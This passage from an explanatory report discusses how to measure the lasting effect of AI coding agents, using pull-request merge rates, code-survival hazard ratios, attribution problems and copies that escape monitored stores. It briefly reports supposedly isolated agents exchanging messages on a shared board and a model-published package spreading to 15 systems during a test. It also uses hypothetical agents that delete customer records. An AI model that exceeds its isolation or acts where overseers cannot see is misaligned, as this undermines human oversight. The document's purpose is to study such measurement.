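Public code repositories provide evidence from live systems because they keep a dated history of every change. A coding agent usually proposes its work as a pull request, a set of changes that a project's maintainers can merge into the shared code or reject. When maintainers merge it, the work leaves the agent's own workspace and other people's programs can start to use it.

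The largest sample here covers infrastructure code, the files that set up servers, networks and access rights. Like agent B's configuration line, a small change to such files can affect many other systems. In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) collected 349,156 pull requests from 49,241 repositories, opened between January 2025 and May 2026. Some came from undisclosed agents, meaning that a person or bot opened the request but its commits carried traces of an agent. Maintainers merged 87.4% of these requests and 78.9% of those from people. But within the same repository, they merged undisclosed agents' requests 4.0 percentage points less often than people's. Both results could hold if people tend to use agents in repositories that merge almost everything. Maintainers merged requests from openly identified agents 8.4 points less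 often than people's, for the same type of change in the same repository.

A merge is weak evidence that anyone examined the change. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that maintainers merged pull requests from all the agents it studied faster, on average, than those from people, and suggests that the agents' requests may be more focused. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared 247 agent-written performance fixes with 128 human ones. Third parties approved the agents' fixes less often, and approved fixes of both kinds merged at the same rate. In one repository, 220 of 283 agent pull requests had a comment from a maintainer's account saying that a crew of AI agents had reviewed them.

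Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) measured how long code survives in *Will It Survive?*. They tracked 648,959 lines that 2,794 merged pull requests added to 215 open-source repositories, following each line from the merge until a later commit changed or deleted it, or until the end of 2025. A line still intact then counts as having lasted at least that long. They compared agents with people using a hazard ratio, which divides the chance that an agent's line is changed or deleted at any moment by the same chance for a person's line. A ratio below 1 means that agents' lines last longer. The ratios compare code only within the same repository, because code in a neglected project tends to last whoever wrote it.

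| What the researchers count | Agents' code changed | People's code changed | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines, each pull request weighted equally | 28.0% | 34.5% | 0.83 (0.75–0.93) |
| Lines, each line weighted equally | 23.4% | 30.1% | 0.91 (0.69–1.20) |
| The same, with third-party and generated files | 23.3% | 50.3% | 0.92 (0.68–1.25) |
| Blocks of adjacent lines | 39.5% | 44.8% | 0.93 (0.85–1.02) |
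| Whole files | 84.2% | 88.2% | 0.97 (0.90–1.04) |

Only the first row shows a difference that is unlikely to be chance. The third row adds third-party and generated files to the watch list, which raises the share of people's lines that changed from 30.1% to 50.3%, because about a third of all the human lines were in such files and tools often rewrite them in bulk. The hazard ratio barely changes, so the large gap between the raw percentages is weak evidence about agents.

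The result also depends on the unit of measurement. By the end of 2025, someone had changed 28% of the agents' lines but 84% of the files the agents had touched. Weighting had a particularly large effect for Devin, an agent sold as an autonomous software engineer. The share of its code that changed was 38.0% with pull requests weighted equally and 23.6% with lines weighted equally, because one pull request contributed 41.6% of its lines.

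The result can also depend on when the work is checked again. In the first two weeks, agents' and people's lines changed at almost the same rate, with a ratio of 1.01. After 90 days the ratio was 0.65. An analyst who checked only once, after 14 days, would have concluded that agents' work lasts as long as people's.

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, ran 88 versions of the analysis on the same repositories. For the agents that people supervise more closely, mostly GitHub Copilot, the size of the effect varied, but its direction almost never changed. The result for Devin depended on how they calculated the uncertainty. When they treated every line as independent, 15 of the 22 versions that compared code across repositories found that Devin's code changed sooner than people's. When they accounted for one commit often changing many lines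 in the same repository, only 3 did, no more than after they shuffled the labels. Comparisons within repositories found no difference.

These results are good evidence that merged agent code isn't generally thrown away within weeks, at least in established open-source projects and for agents from 2025. They don't show that the code is good, because unnoticed flaws also count as surviving code. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study in which 22.7% of the agent-introduced flaws found by automatic code checks were still in the latest version of the repositories. Survival rates also don't measure how many programs use the code, so a line in a payment system counts the same as one in an unused demo.

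The benchmarks were designed to measure task success, and the repository studies were designed to measure maintenance. Anyone who uses either as a proxy for empowerment has to argue that the changes an agent made are representative of the changes it could make.

### Influence that the agent never used

That argument often fails because an agent that could change the configuration line but never does gets the same score as an agent without access. Counting permitted tool calls distinguishes the two agents.

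Comparing the records with those from a run without the agent does improve on transfer entropy in one respect. Transfer entropy is zero for an agent that deletes every new customer record, but the comparison shows 100 of every 100 new records missing. For an agent that deletes a random half, it shows 50 missing. The comparison detects the first agent's effect because its baseline is a run without the agent, whereas mutual information compares the agent's actions with one another.

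Like effective empowerment, the score depends on the agent's tasks. If agent B had been told to write 40 reports, it would have scored like agent A.

### Credit and the choice of stores

The choice of watch list can reverse a ranking, just as the choice of state did for the notes agent and the accounts agent. Agent A ranks higher if the list covers only the shared folder, where it changed 40 items and agent B changed none, but agent B ranks higher if the list covers only configuration files, where it changed one and agent A changed none. Fixing the list in advance stops a developer from picking the more flattering one, but it still misses changes to a store that nobody thought of, such as the board on which supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged messages.

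It can be hard to tell who made a change, even in a repository that records an author for every commit. Rahman and colleagues inspected 325 merged pull requests that their dataset attributed to agents. The agent had made all the substantive changes in 67% of them, an agent and a person had both contributed in 22%, and a person had made them all in 6%. They couldn't tell in the remaining 5%. Agents' work can also be attributed to people. After removing automation bots, Barrak and colleagues found traces of an agent in about one in eight of the pull requests that appeared to be people's own work.

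Rahman and colleagues also found, in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, that people made most of the later modifications to agents' code, whichever unit and time window they used. Suppose an agent writes a 100-line program and a colleague rewrites 60 of the lines over the next month. The survival count is 40 whether the program exists only because the agent started it or works only because the colleague repaired it.

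Comparison with a run without the agent answers a narrower question exactly, but the result can differ from the survival count. If a colleague would have made agent B's change the next morning anyway, the agent's lasting effect is zero, even though its line is still in the file after 30 days. The comparison can also count shared work twice. If one agent writes a script that updates 12 services and another schedules it, removing either agent would leave all 12 unchanged. Each agent therefore gets credit for all 12, and the total is 24.

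### Copies elsewhere

A snapshot covers only the listed stores, and copies can quickly spread beyond them. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a software package one of its models published during a test had run on 15 systems (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). A snapshot of a public package registry shows one new entry whether nobody installs the package or a million people do. If the registry later removes the entry, the change looks temporary, even though installed copies may still be running.

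Code has the same problem, because anyone who downloaded a repository before a deletion keeps the deleted files. An analyst can sometimes extend the watch list with download logs or delivery records, which show that a copy left but usually not whether anyone used it or passed it on. So when an agent can publish or send things, the counts of survivors and dependents are minimums, and a count of zero may only mean that the copies are somewhere the analyst can't look.
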